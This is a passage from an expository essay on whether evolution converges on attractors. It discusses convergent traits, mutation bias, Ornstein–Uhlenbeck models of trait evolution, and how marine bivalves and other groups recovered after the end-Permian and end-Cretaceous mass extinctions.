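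This reply weakens the evidence from unique traits but doesn't provide evidence for attraction. A single occurrence is very weak evidence of how likely a trait was to evolve. If origins occur independently at a steady rate, seeing exactly one is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with an expected number anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6. A trait that evolved once could therefore be one that only one replay of evolution in forty would produce, or one that almost every replay would produce.

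### Relatives as repeated starts

The philosophers Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal argued in 2015 that much convergence is a poor substitute for rerunning evolution, because the converging lineages inherited the same genes and ways of building a body. The sixty-one origins would then be closer to Lenski's twelve flasks, which all began with one strain, than to sixty-one trials with different starting points.

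The repeated origins of C4 photosynthesis aren't all fully independent, which somewhat weakens them as evidence of attraction. The grasses have about twice as many origins as any other plant family, according to *C3–C4 intermediacy in grasses*, so many of the starting points were related. *Independent and Parallel Evolution of New Genes by Gene Duplication* compares two grass lineages that evolved C4 separately and finds 21 genes that both had duplicated and kept. Some close relatives even acquired parts of the C4 machinery from one another by interbreeding, as *Introgression and repeated co‐option facilitated the recurrent emergence of C4 photosynthesis* describes.

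The same problem can occur between very distant relatives. Orgogozo gives the example of aphids, gall midges and spider mites, which each gained the ability to make carotenoids, a group of coloured pigments, by picking up the same cluster of genes from different fungi. She also reports that 111 genes account for 611 of the 1,008 known cases in which biologists have linked a gene to a difference between populations or species. That count exaggerates the repetition, because researchers often check first whether a gene that mattered in one species also matters in another.

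Among fish in sulfide springs, close relatives were no more alike in their responses than distant ones. This doesn't answer the objection, because even fish that separated 40 million years ago began with much the same biochemistry for dealing with hydrogen sulfide. The chemical attacks a process that almost all animals use to get energy, and the genes that detoxify it are older than animals. The distance between two starting points depends on the trait, so a family tree is only a rough guide to it.

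Better evidence comes from lineages that reached the same function by different routes. Several distantly related lizards have evolved a dewlap, a flap of throat skin that they extend to signal to rivals. Because a complicated set of bones pushes the flap out, Hagman and Ord (2016) expected few ways to build one, but they found that different lineages had modified the bones differently. A comparison of 12 anole genomes likewise found no excess of matching amino acid changes in Caribbean species with similar bodies. Shared ancestry may still have helped these anoles converge, but it didn't restrict them to one genetic path.

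### Forms that mutation produces often

Lineages could also converge because mutation produces some forms far more often than others. Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis showed this in 2014 with computer simulations of RNA molecules, whose sequences determine the shapes they fold into. Huge numbers of sequences fold into some shapes and very few into others. Populations often settled on a common shape because it turned up first, even when a rarer one was fitter. In 2022 Iain Johnston and colleagues similarly argued that simple, symmetric structures take less information to specify, so random mutations produce them more often, and they may be common for that reason alone.

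An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a population of 10,000 can acquire form A, with a 1 percent advantage, or form B, with a 5 percent advantage. Mutation produces A once in 100,000 births and B once in 100 million. A new A arises every 10 generations and has about a 2 percent chance of taking over, so the average wait for a successful one is about 500 generations. The average wait for a successful B is about 105,000 generations. A would take over first in about 199 of 200 such populations.

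Biologists who surveyed those populations soon afterwards would find nearly perfect convergence on the worse form. Selection explains part of this convergence, because without selection A would take about 100,000 generations to become universal instead of 500. But mutation determines which of the two improvements the population reaches first. Once A is universal, B still has an advantage of about 4 percent over it and takes over after about another 130,000 generations on average, so the target looks like A over a few thousand generations but is B over a few million.

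A convergent form should turn up regardless of how the animals live if bias in mutation or development alone explains it, but it should go with a particular way of life if selection is drawing lineages towards it. Anoles seem to fit the second case, since short legs recur in lizards that live on twigs. In *Repeated modification of early limb morphogenesis programmes*, Sanger, Revell and colleagues (2011) trace the differences in leg length on different islands to changes early in the growth of the embryo's limbs. Development may therefore explain why the lizards take the same embryonic route, and selection may explain which ones end up with short legs.

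The crab form is harder to interpret. Crab-like animals live almost everywhere from coral reefs to mountain streams, so no particular habitat obviously explains the shape. Wolfe told Scientific American that having a crab body may give no advantage in itself and may result from something else in the animal. Discover's *Evolution Only Thinks About One Thing, and It’s Crabs* describes another possibility, that old genes and patterns of development steer these animals into a small set of body plans. In that case, the five origins would show that these animals can reach only a small part of the configuration space, but would show very little about what selection favours. The seven or more losses of the crab form count against a strict version of this idea, since they show that lineages can evolve away from it.

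Scossa and colleagues think that selection, constraint and drift usually act together, and that the literature on plant chemistry overstates the role of selection. Caffeine production has evolved several times, for instance, but caffeine is a fairly simple molecule at the end of a short pathway, and a plant's ability to make it depends heavily on which members of one gene family its ancestors happened to keep.

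### Estimating the pull

Biologists can test for attraction more directly with a mathematical model called the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. For the average value of a trait in a species, X, it says

dX = a(m − X)dt + s dW.

Here m is the optimum, a is the strength of the pull towards it, s is the size of the random changes, and dW is a random step with an average of zero. If a is zero, the trait changes at random with no tendency to return to m, which biologists call Brownian motion.

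Over a time t, the distance from the optimum is on average multiplied by e^(−at), so it halves every ln(2)/a. If a is 0.1 per million years, this half-life is about 6.9 million years. A lizard lineage that starts with legs 20 mm longer than the optimum would on average be 10 mm away after 6.9 million years, 5 mm after 13.9 million and 2 mm after 23 million.

The noise keeps the lineages from settling exactly at m. Suppose s is 1 mm, meaning that random change alone would give separate lineages a standard deviation of 1 mm after a million years. With the same pull as before, their standard deviation around the optimum would level off at s/√(2a), or about 2.2 mm. Without a pull, it would reach 7.1 mm after 50 million years and keep growing. So m and the spread around it describe a target, and the half-life measures how quickly lineages approach it. If the half-life is 100 million years and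 the group is only 40 million years old, the pull has had little effect.

The model can be fitted to living species if their family tree is known. Under Brownian motion, two species differ more the longer ago they separated. A strong pull erases that history, so species that share an optimum may be as alike if they separated long ago as if they separated recently. Thomas Hansen introduced this use of the model in 1997, with the teeth of fossil horses as his example. Grabowski, Pienaar and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Cautionary Note on “A Cautionary Note”* that he estimated one optimum for grass-eating horses and another for leaf-eating ones, to test whether diet affected tooth height.

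A lineage in this model might take millions of years to close half the gap to m, whereas stick insects close about half the gap to their balance point in one year. Selection within a population can work much faster than the model's pull, so a long half-life probably reflects something other than the speed of selection, such as optima that shift slowly as the environment and the rest of the body change. Hansen interpreted m as an average over the separate optima of many species that share a way of life.

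### A test on island lizards

In 2013 Mahler, Ingram and colleagues applied this model to the anoles in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*. Their method doesn't use information about which species belong to which ecomorph. It starts with a single optimum for the whole family tree and adds new ones on branches where they improve the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. It then merges optima wherever separate lineages can share one.

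Some lineages would share an optimum by chance, as Anole Annals' *World Congress Of Herpetology 7* (2012), an early report on the work, points out. *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* sorts island and mainland anoles into 73 body types and reconstructs between 221 and 264 changes from one type to another. With more changes than types, some repeats are unavoidable. Mahler and colleagues therefore simulated evolution without shared optima and counted how often lineages still converged. The real lizards converged more often than the simulated ones. In a second test, which didn't use the model, they measured the difference in body shape between each species and the most similar species on another island. The average difference was much smaller than chance would produce.

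The comparison with chance rules out random wandering, but not every alternative to selection. Anole embryos may vary more readily in some directions than in others, a bias the simulated lizards lacked. The match between build and perch is therefore still essential to the case for selection.

Other researchers find the likeness less complete. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* reports significant convergence in five of the six ecomorphs, with trunk anoles as the exception. *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton* examines the skeletons of 95 species and calls the convergence "moderate, but consistent". Crown-giant, twig and grass-bush anoles had distinct skeletons, while the other ecomorphs overlapped.

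### How often the model finds a pull that isn't there

Cooper, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of Ornstein Uhlenbeck models*, simulated traits evolving by Brownian motion, with no pull, on 56,000 family trees. They applied the standard test for whether adding a pull improves the fit, which should give a false positive 5 percent of the time. The actual rate depended on the number of species and on when the tree's branches had split.

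| Species in the tree | False alarms |
|---|---|
| 25 | 9.3–19.1% |
| 50 | 7.4–13.6% |
| 100 | 5.8–12.2% |
| 200 | 5.1–8.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.9–6.9% |

The median tree in the published studies surveyed had 58 species. Small measurement errors also strongly affected the results. These errors make two close relatives look more different than they are, and a pull that erased their shared history would also make them differ more.

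Grabowski and colleagues replied that the false positives are mostly harmless. The fitted pull usually had such a long half-life that the trait would behave almost exactly as it does under Brownian motion, as anyone who checked the estimate as well as the test result would see. They also pointed out that Cooper and colleagues tested only models with one optimum, whereas Hansen's question was whether species in different niches have different optima. A dozen species can sometimes be enough to answer that question.

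The reply is persuasive about false pulls, but a good fit to a model with several optima can't establish that lineages have come to resemble each other. *Challenges and advances in measuring phenotypic convergence* describes simulations in which lineages that had become less alike were assigned the same optimum, and models with several optima still often fit better than simpler ones. Researchers therefore also have to check the distances between lineages. The anole study did so with its second test, and its simulations are the kind of safeguard that Cooper and colleagues recommend.

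### Which starting points lead there

The anoles on the four islands all descend from other anoles. They have been diversifying there for tens of millions of years, and because the peaks are in similar positions, Losos infers that the peaks have stayed in place for much of that time. Many lineages also stayed near a peak after reaching it. In *Adaptation, Speciation, and Convergence*, Losos, Glor and colleagues note that a single ecomorph can include up to 14 similar species on one island. This supports a basin that contains the ancestral island anoles and their early descendants, but gives no reason to think that the basin contains frogs or even other families of lizard.

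The study of 73 body types finds 26 that evolved on both the mainland and the islands, so the basins of some anole forms extend beyond the Caribbean. But 11 to 14 types evolved only once on the islands, and 9 to 13 evolved only once on the mainland. Island size may also matter. Mahler and colleagues suggest that lineages with more land are better able to reach new peaks, which would mean that a lineage can miss a target because it has too little room.

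Crabs might be a rarer case, in which lineages returned to a form they had lost. *A comprehensive and integrative reconstruction of evolutionary history for Anomura (Crustacea: Decapoda)* reconstructs a crab-like ancestor for all the false crabs. If that is right, some descendants became squat lobsters or hermit crabs, and three lineages later became crab-like again, returning to the target form by different routes. However, other reconstructions begin with a hermit crab, and Wolfe and colleagues regard the form of the earliest crabs as uncertain. The most extensive genetic studies include only about 2 percent of the species.

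The further apart lineages start, the more broadly the target has to be defined for them to converge on it. Wolfe and colleagues note that convergence is common among lineages that separated less than about 20 million years ago, and that traits that evolved separately in much older lineages usually match less precisely. According to Orgogozo, organs that detect light have arisen in at least 49 animal lineages, but they fall into six types, ranging from a patch of sensitive cells to an eye with a lens. Among animals, the basin for "a camera eye" is smaller than the very large basin for "some organ that detects light", but it still includes animals as different as octopuses and vertebrates.

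Orgogozo also quotes the palaeontologist George McGhee's prediction that any large, fast swimmers in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa would have streamlined bodies like those of porpoises and sharks. The physics of water makes this prediction reasonable, but it applies only to animals that are already large and fast, and it doesn't address whether anything on Europa would start to swim. Similarly, C4 evolved in plants that already had leaves and Rubisco, mostly after the air had lost much of its carbon dioxide, and the twig anoles descend from lizards that could already climb. A lineage inside such a basin has already taken up the relevant way of life.

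## Mass extinctions as large disturbances

In the laboratory, damaged *E. coli* regained much of their lost fitness within 200 generations, and wild stick insects close about half the gap to their balance point in a year. Those disturbances were small. Most species died out within a geologically short time at the end of the Permian, about 252 million years ago, and again at the end of the Cretaceous, 66 million years ago. If evolution returns to a target after shocks of that size, the target's basin of attraction must be very broad.

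### How many species died

Most species leave no fossils, so palaeontologists count the genera that disappeared and estimate the loss of species from that. A genus is a group of closely related species, and it leaves a trace if any one of them does. If every genus had two species, each of which lived or died independently, a 64 percent loss of genera would mean that about 80 percent of species died, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But close relatives often survive or die together, which lowers the estimate. If they always did, a 64 percent loss of genera would mean a 64 percent loss of species.

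The palaeontologist Steven Stanley corrected for this in 2016 and estimated that the end-Permian extinction killed about 81 percent of marine species. Earlier estimates were often between 90 and 96 percent, which Stanley attributed to combining the event with another extinction several million years earlier. *Contrasting responses of functional diversity to major losses in taxonomic diversity* (Edie, Jablonski and Valentine, 2018) gives a range of 81 to 85 percent from his work, and 61 to 64 percent for marine genera.

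The usual estimate is that the end-Cretaceous extinction wiped out about three quarters of all species. Marine bivalves, which include clams, mussels and scallops, lost about the same share, according to a 2025 article on the news site The Invading Sea by a scientist who studies them.

Gaps in the fossil record can make an extinction look worse than it was. Some groups vanish from the rocks at a mass extinction and reappear millions of years later, which palaeontologists call the Lazarus effect. Edie, Jablonski and Valentine found it in 15 of 50 bivalve families around the end-Permian extinction and in 12 of 78 around the end-Cretaceous one. Anyone who compared only the rocks from just before and just after each extinction would have counted all 27 families as extinct. The researchers therefore counted a family as a survivor if it appeared at any later time.

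Gaps in the fossil record also make the timing of extinctions uncertain. At Meishan in China, the best-known site for the end-Permian event, the losses of two groups of shelled animals may be as much as 1.2 million years apart, according to Jablonski and Edie (2025), in *Mass extinctions and their rebounds*. The site may therefore record two separate extinctions or a single long one.

Researchers estimate recovery time by dating rocks and finding when some measure of variety first matches or passes its earlier level, so estimates depend on the measure. Zhong-Qiang Chen and Michael Benton estimated in 2012 that complex, stable communities reappeared 8 to 9 million years after the end-Permian extinction. *Taxonomic and ecologic transitions in Triassic marine bivalve communities* reports that the number of bivalve genera began to rise worldwide in the Olenekian age, within about five million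 years of the extinction, and that ecological recovery followed in the Anisian, roughly five to ten million years after it. After the end-Cretaceous extinction, the shelled plankton called foraminifera took about ten million years to regain their number of species, and mammals took more than ten million to evolve jaws for new ways of feeding.

### What the asteroid changed

The asteroid that struck what is now Mexico at the end of the Cretaceous changed the state of the living world by killing organisms. It also threw up dust and sulfur that darkened and cooled the planet, changing which organisms were fit. In the earlier picture, the deaths moved the ball and the change in climate reshaped the valley. In *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns*, Ying, Monteiro and colleagues link the losses at sea to both the sudden darkness and the organisms' body size.

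How much a shock reshapes the valley depends on its circumstances as well as its size. Jablonski and Edie suggest that the asteroid might have done less harm if it had not hit sulfate-rich rock while volcanoes were erupting in India. The Siberian eruptions at the end of the Permian forced molten rock into coal-rich sediments when the continents had joined together and sea level was low. The Ontong Java Plateau under the Pacific is the largest volcanic province, but its eruptions may have had milder effects because they came through ocean crust that contained little coal or sulfate.

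In judging whether evolution optimizes, it matters whether a disturbance moved the ball or reshaped the valley. If the valley is unchanged and the ball does not come back, the basin was too narrow to include the place where the ball was pushed. If the valley has changed permanently, the old target no longer exists, and a system that settles somewhere new may be optimizing as well as before. Testing for a return therefore requires a case in which the old conditions came back.

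Rudists were bivalves that could grow more than a metre long. They lived in warm, shallow Cretaceous seas, where some may have fed with the help of algae in their tissues, and died out at the end of the period. Edie, Collins and Jablonski (2025), in *The end-Cretaceous mass extinction restructured functional diversity*, point out that warm, shallow seas rich in carbonate have existed since then, yet two ways of life that only rudists had, if they did live with algae, have never re-evolved. Rudists had been separate from all other bivalves for at least 200 million years, and no surviving bivalve grew in a similar way. In the replicator equation, a type whose share falls to zero stays at zero. Mutation can sometimes bring a lost type back, but apparently not when the survivors are so distantly related and grow so differently.

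The answer also depends on where we put the boundary between system and disturbance, as it did for the Johns Hopkins researcher's satellite. If the asteroid is outside the system, it disturbed the course of life, and we can ask whether life returned to that course. If the system is the whole solar system, the impact was not a disturbance, and the Cretaceous world was already heading toward one of mammals and birds.

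Nagel's requirement of independence is a good reason to treat the asteroid as outside the system, since dinosaurs could not affect its path. The case is a little less clear for volcanoes, because the coal that the Siberian magma heated was the remains of plants. The answer also depends on timescale. An impact is a rare accident over ten million years, but impacts and eruptions recur over four billion, and a description that leaves them out covers only the quiet intervals.

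### Lineages that did not return

Lineages lost in mass extinctions, such as trilobites and non-bird dinosaurs, never reappear. A defender of the attractor view might still hope that extinctions remove the lineages that selection was already removing, leaving survivors further along the same path.

In 1986 the palaeontologist David Jablonski compared the traits that helped Late Cretaceous snails and bivalves from the coasts of North America survive in normal times and at the mass extinction. In normal times, a genus lasted longer if it contained many species or if its species had wide geographic ranges. At the mass extinction neither trait helped, but a wide range for the genus as a whole did, however its individual species were spread. Later work has found similar contrasts, although Jablonski and Edie stress that the results vary between groups and events. They think that most of the traits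 that protect animals in normal times stop helping when a disturbance is large enough.

The traits that helped animals survive also differed between extinctions. *How predictable are mass extinction events?* (2023) sorts the marine animals that lived just before the end-Permian, end-Triassic and end-Cretaceous events into 117 combinations of traits, 55 of which existed before only one of the three events, and finds a different pattern of survival each time. Lineages could hardly have been adapting to disturbances that came tens of millions of years apart and favoured different traits. In *Towards a unified framework to study causality in Earth–life systems*, Dolby (2021) suggests that a meteor may remove lineages at random, whereas slow processes such as mountain building affect them in consistent ways.

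Traits can also survive because they happen to belong to a lineage that survived for another reason, and sea urchins may be an example. A sea urchin's shell is made of columns of plates, and in Permian species certain zones each had between one and eight columns. Gómez-Márquez (2020) draws on the palaeontologist Douglas Erwin in *What are the principles that govern life?* to report that all later sea urchins descend from one or two species that survived the end-Permian extinction. Those survivors had two columns in each of these zones, and their descendants have had two ever since. Erwin thought it equally likely that having two columns was an advantage or that the survivors were lucky.

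The number of survivors is probably too low, because Jablonski and Edie list sea urchins among the groups in which more lineages survived the end-Permian extinction than the known fossil genera that cross the boundary. Some survivors therefore left no fossils that anyone has found. But the main point stands even if a handful of species carried the two-column pattern through. The pattern has lasted 250 million years since then, but that is poor evidence that it is an attractor, because no one has seen sea urchins lose it and regain it. Gómez-Márquez treats having plates as inevitable and their number as chance, which amounts to saying that evolution has a target only at the coarser level of description.

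Some groups survive an extinction but never recover. Jablonski has called such a group a "dead clade walking" (a clade is an ancestor and all its descendants). Other groups diversify but fill only part of the space left by those that died out. After the ammonites went extinct at the end of the Cretaceous, their relatives the nautiloids evolved a wider range of shell shapes, but never the full range that ammonites had covered, perhaps because the walls inside a nautiloid's shell are simpler. The ammonite shapes were still possible for a mollusc, but nautiloids started too far away to reach them.

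### Is there a ceiling on the number of species?

Newly evolved species could bring the number of species back to its old level after a mass extinction, even though extinct lineages do not return. Jablonski and Edie report that after every mass extinction the number of kinds of organism has recovered to its earlier level or exceeded it. Whether this is a return to a target depends on why the number recovered.

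One explanation is that the Earth has room for a limited number of species. If N is the number of species, K the ceiling and r the growth rate when species are few, the standard model is

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K).

If diversity has a ceiling, K, the number of species, N, grows quickly after an extinction, and its growth slows towards zero as N approaches K. N ends at K from any start above zero, so the ceiling is a small target with a very broad basin of attraction. On the other view, there is no ceiling, and species multiply at a steady average rate. An extinction then reduces N, which later passes its old value only because it would have kept rising anyway, so diversity has no end state.

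Bivalves allow a rough check. Of 438 genera, 172 survived the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, and today there are 1,349. Steady growth from 172 to 1,349 over 66 million years would mean a rate of about 3.1 percent per million years, and at that rate bivalves would have needed about 30 million years to get back to 438. According to studies that Jablonski and Edie cite, new genera appeared in a burst immediately after the extinction. The rate then fell, as the ceiling model predicts, but it settled at a higher level than before the extinction. If there is a ceiling, it has risen, since there are now three times as many genera as before the extinction. Part of that increase may be due to missing fossils, because zoologists know living bivalves far better than Cretaceous ones.

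The dispute extends beyond bivalves. In 2015 the ecologists Daniel Rabosky and Allen Hurlbert argued that environmental limits largely determine how many species a continent holds, while Luke Harmon and Susan Harrison argued that the number keeps changing and has no such bound. Bivalves provide evidence for both sides. Twelve bivalve ways of life have evolved since the end-Cretaceous extinction, and none contains more than six genera today, although more than half of them appeared over 28 million years ago. Edie, Collins and Jablonski see this as a sign of long-lasting limits on how many genera particular roles can hold, but allow that the lineages in those roles may simply be slow to produce new genera. Berke, Jablonski and colleagues (2014), in *Origination and Immigration Drive Latitudinal Gradients in Marine Functional Diversity*, examined 5,571 living bivalve species and found no sign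 that crowding in the tropics has stopped new species from forming there. A limit could apply to one way of life, such as boring into rock, without applying to bivalves in general.

### Ecological roles after the extinction

A target of filled roles stood the best chance of surviving a mass extinction, since different species can fill the same role. Edie, Jablonski and Valentine tested this with bivalves. They defined a role, or functional group, by four features:

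- how the animal feeds,
- where it lives relative to the sea floor,
- whether and how it attaches itself,
- whether it can move about or swim.

A cockle that burrows just below the surface, moves freely and filters food from the water would have a different role from a mussel fixed to a rock. The scheme allows 567 combinations, and bivalves filled 52 of them in the periods studied. Edie, Collins and Jablonski later repeated the end-Cretaceous analysis with more genera.

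| | End-Permian | End-Cretaceous (2018 study) | End-Cretaceous (2025 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivalve genera lost | 76% | 64% | 61% |
| Roles before the extinction | 17 | 30 | 37 |
| Roles lost | 0 or 1 | at most 2 | 1 or 2 |

The uncertainty comes from extinct groups such as the rudists. If the rudists did not live with algae, other bivalves shared one of their two roles, but the other role still disappeared when the rudists died out.

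Chance alone would rarely produce so few losses. The 2025 study simulated the end-Cretaceous event 1,000 times, picking 172 survivors at random from the 438 genera each time. In 96 percent of the simulations, three or more roles were lost. A role with one genus had only about a 39 percent chance of surviving random extinction, yet every role with ten or fewer genera survived. This result is not decisive on its own, since chance would produce it about once in 25 tries, but the end-Permian data point the same way. It is still unclear what protected the rare roles. The groups thought to have lived with algae lost nearly all their genera, but no other way of feeding consistently helped or harmed a genus, and roles shared by many distant relatives did no better than the rest. Edie, Jablonski and Valentine list other possibilities, such as most roles including at least one genus with a very wide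 range.

The categories are narrow enough to reveal a loss of roles, because many of them empty toward the poles along modern coasts. Between the tropics and the poles, the number of bivalve species falls by 81 to 98 percent, which is comparable to the end-Permian loss. Only 19 of the 48 tropical roles occur in the Arctic, and only 16 in the Antarctic.

These results show robustness, but not a return to the target. If nearly every role kept an occupant throughout, the sea floor never left the target, though it may have come close. An earlier study compared the end-Permian sea floor to a ship with a skeleton crew, in which every post is filled but few have a backup. A second shock of the same size within a million years might have emptied many roles, even though the first emptied almost none.

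Evidence of an actual return has to come from roles that emptied and were filled again, of which there are several cases. The end-Cretaceous extinction wiped out whole groups of fast-swimming fish, and other fish quickly took up the same way of life. On land, the end-Triassic extinction, about 201 million years ago, may have emptied as many as 17 roles, most of which new or surviving groups soon refilled. However, the study behind this estimate put the loss of genera at 96 percent, which may reflect poor sampling. If animals were present but left no fossils, some of the roles were never empty.

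Bivalves have separately evolved partnerships with light-using algae in each of the last three geological eras. The end-Permian and end-Cretaceous extinctions each killed all, or nearly all, the lineages that lived this way. Today's giant clams are the latest example. Edie, Collins and Jablonski call this way of life a "fatal attractor". Lineages have reached it from different starting points and after disturbances, as Flint's definition requires, but they do not seem to last once they get there.

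Individual families recovered much less well than the sea floor as a whole. In the end-Cretaceous extinction, bivalve families lost an ecological role 16 times, and only two families ever regained one. One was the scallops, which lost the ability to swim and evolved it again. Usually another family still filled the role, so there was no vacancy for the family that had lost it.

The distribution of genera among roles has changed more. Edie, Collins and Jablonski describe what happened to bivalves as a rebound, in which the number of genera rises again in a different pattern, rather than a recovery, in which the old order comes back. Before the extinction, a few roles held most of the genera. The survivors were spread more evenly, and today a few roles again hold most of the genera, but the ranking has changed. Compared with simulations in which roles grew in proportion to their number of survivors,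 10 roles have more genera today than expected by chance, 23 have fewer and 14 have about as many as expected. Still, most of the roles that had the most genera before the extinction are in the top quarter today, and most of those that had few still have few.

It is also unclear whether the set of roles is a fixed target. In *Limited role of functional differentiation in early diversification of animals*, Knope, Heim and colleagues (2015) assigned 18,621 genera of marine animals to ways of life and found that the variety of these increased over time, especially during recovery from the end-Permian and end-Cretaceous extinctions. This suggests that the extinctions helped to enlarge the set of roles. In a doctoral thesis, Woods (2025) found no overall trend in the functional diversity of marine invertebrates from the Late Cretaceous to a few million years ago, and no drop at the end-Cretaceous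 extinction. The studies cover different spans, so both could be right, but anyone who claims that life returns to a given set of roles needs to specify which period's roles they mean.

In *Punctuated ecological equilibrium in mammal communities over evolutionary time scales*, Blanco, Calatayud and colleagues (2021) studied mammals between mass extinctions, grouping fossil communities from the past 21 million years by the ecological roles of their species. The mix of roles stayed the same for long stretches while the species kept changing. Mixes with a wider variety of roles lasted longer, but the species in them were no safer from extinction. In the press release on idw, Blanco warned that protecting such communities would not necessarily prevent the loss of species in the long run.

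In 2025 Blanco and colleagues reported only two major ecological shifts among large hoofed mammals in 60 million years. One came about 21 million years ago, when a land bridge joined Africa to Eurasia, and the other about 10 million years ago, as the climate dried and grassland spread. Both times the environment had changed, which fits a change in the attractor better than a disturbance that pushed the system out of it.

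### The rim, and who is left to measure it

A mass extinction can push life out of its basin of attraction at one level of description and leave it well inside at another, so Flint's remark that a system dies when it passes the edge of its basin is too simple here. The end-Cretaceous extinction wiped out the rudists and the ammonites and rearranged sea-floor communities, but left bacteria largely unaffected. Ecological roles persisted but changed in rank, so "death" is also a poor description of what happened to them.

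For life as a whole, the question is how far away the edge of the basin is. Life's persistence is a trivial target unless the basin includes lifeless planets. The share of species lost is a poor measure of the distance to the edge. If ten million species each had an independent 99.9 percent chance of dying, about 10,000 would survive, and life could recover from those. The greater danger is a disturbance that kills everything for the same reason, such as one that boils the oceans, and it might look very different from a worse version of the end-Permian extinction. In Morr and colleagues' terms, surviving five mass extinctions shows that life's minimal critical shock is larger than five particular shocks, in the directions they came from.

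Even this evidence is flawed, because anyone who can look back at their own planet's history will find that life survived. Suppose a thousand planets like the Earth each suffer five mass extinctions, and each event has a 50 percent chance of ending all life. About 31 planets will still have life afterwards, and any scientists who evolve on them will find that life survived all five events. If each event had carried only a 1 percent risk, about 951 planets would still have life, and their scientists would find the same record. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes us underestimate the risk of the worst catastrophes.

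The philosopher Teruji Thomas has disputed that the effect is a bias, and one possible argument against calling it a bias uses the same planets. Scientists are about thirty times as likely to exist on any given planet if the risk was 1 percent as they are if it was one in two. If we may treat our own existence as evidence, it favours the lower risk by that factor, but if we have to take our existence for granted before looking at the record, it favours neither. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right, and fossil evidence can't resolve the disagreement.

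The problem is much smaller for most of the other evidence. Scientists could have evolved on Earth whether or not rock-boring clams survived the end of the Cretaceous, and whether bivalves lost two roles or twelve. Our existence also didn't depend on a fixed ranking of the roles on the sea floor. It probably did depend on some land vertebrates surviving each extinction and on new large animals evolving within a few tens of millions of years. How quickly land animals recovered may therefore be a less trustworthy guide to other planets than the history of clams.
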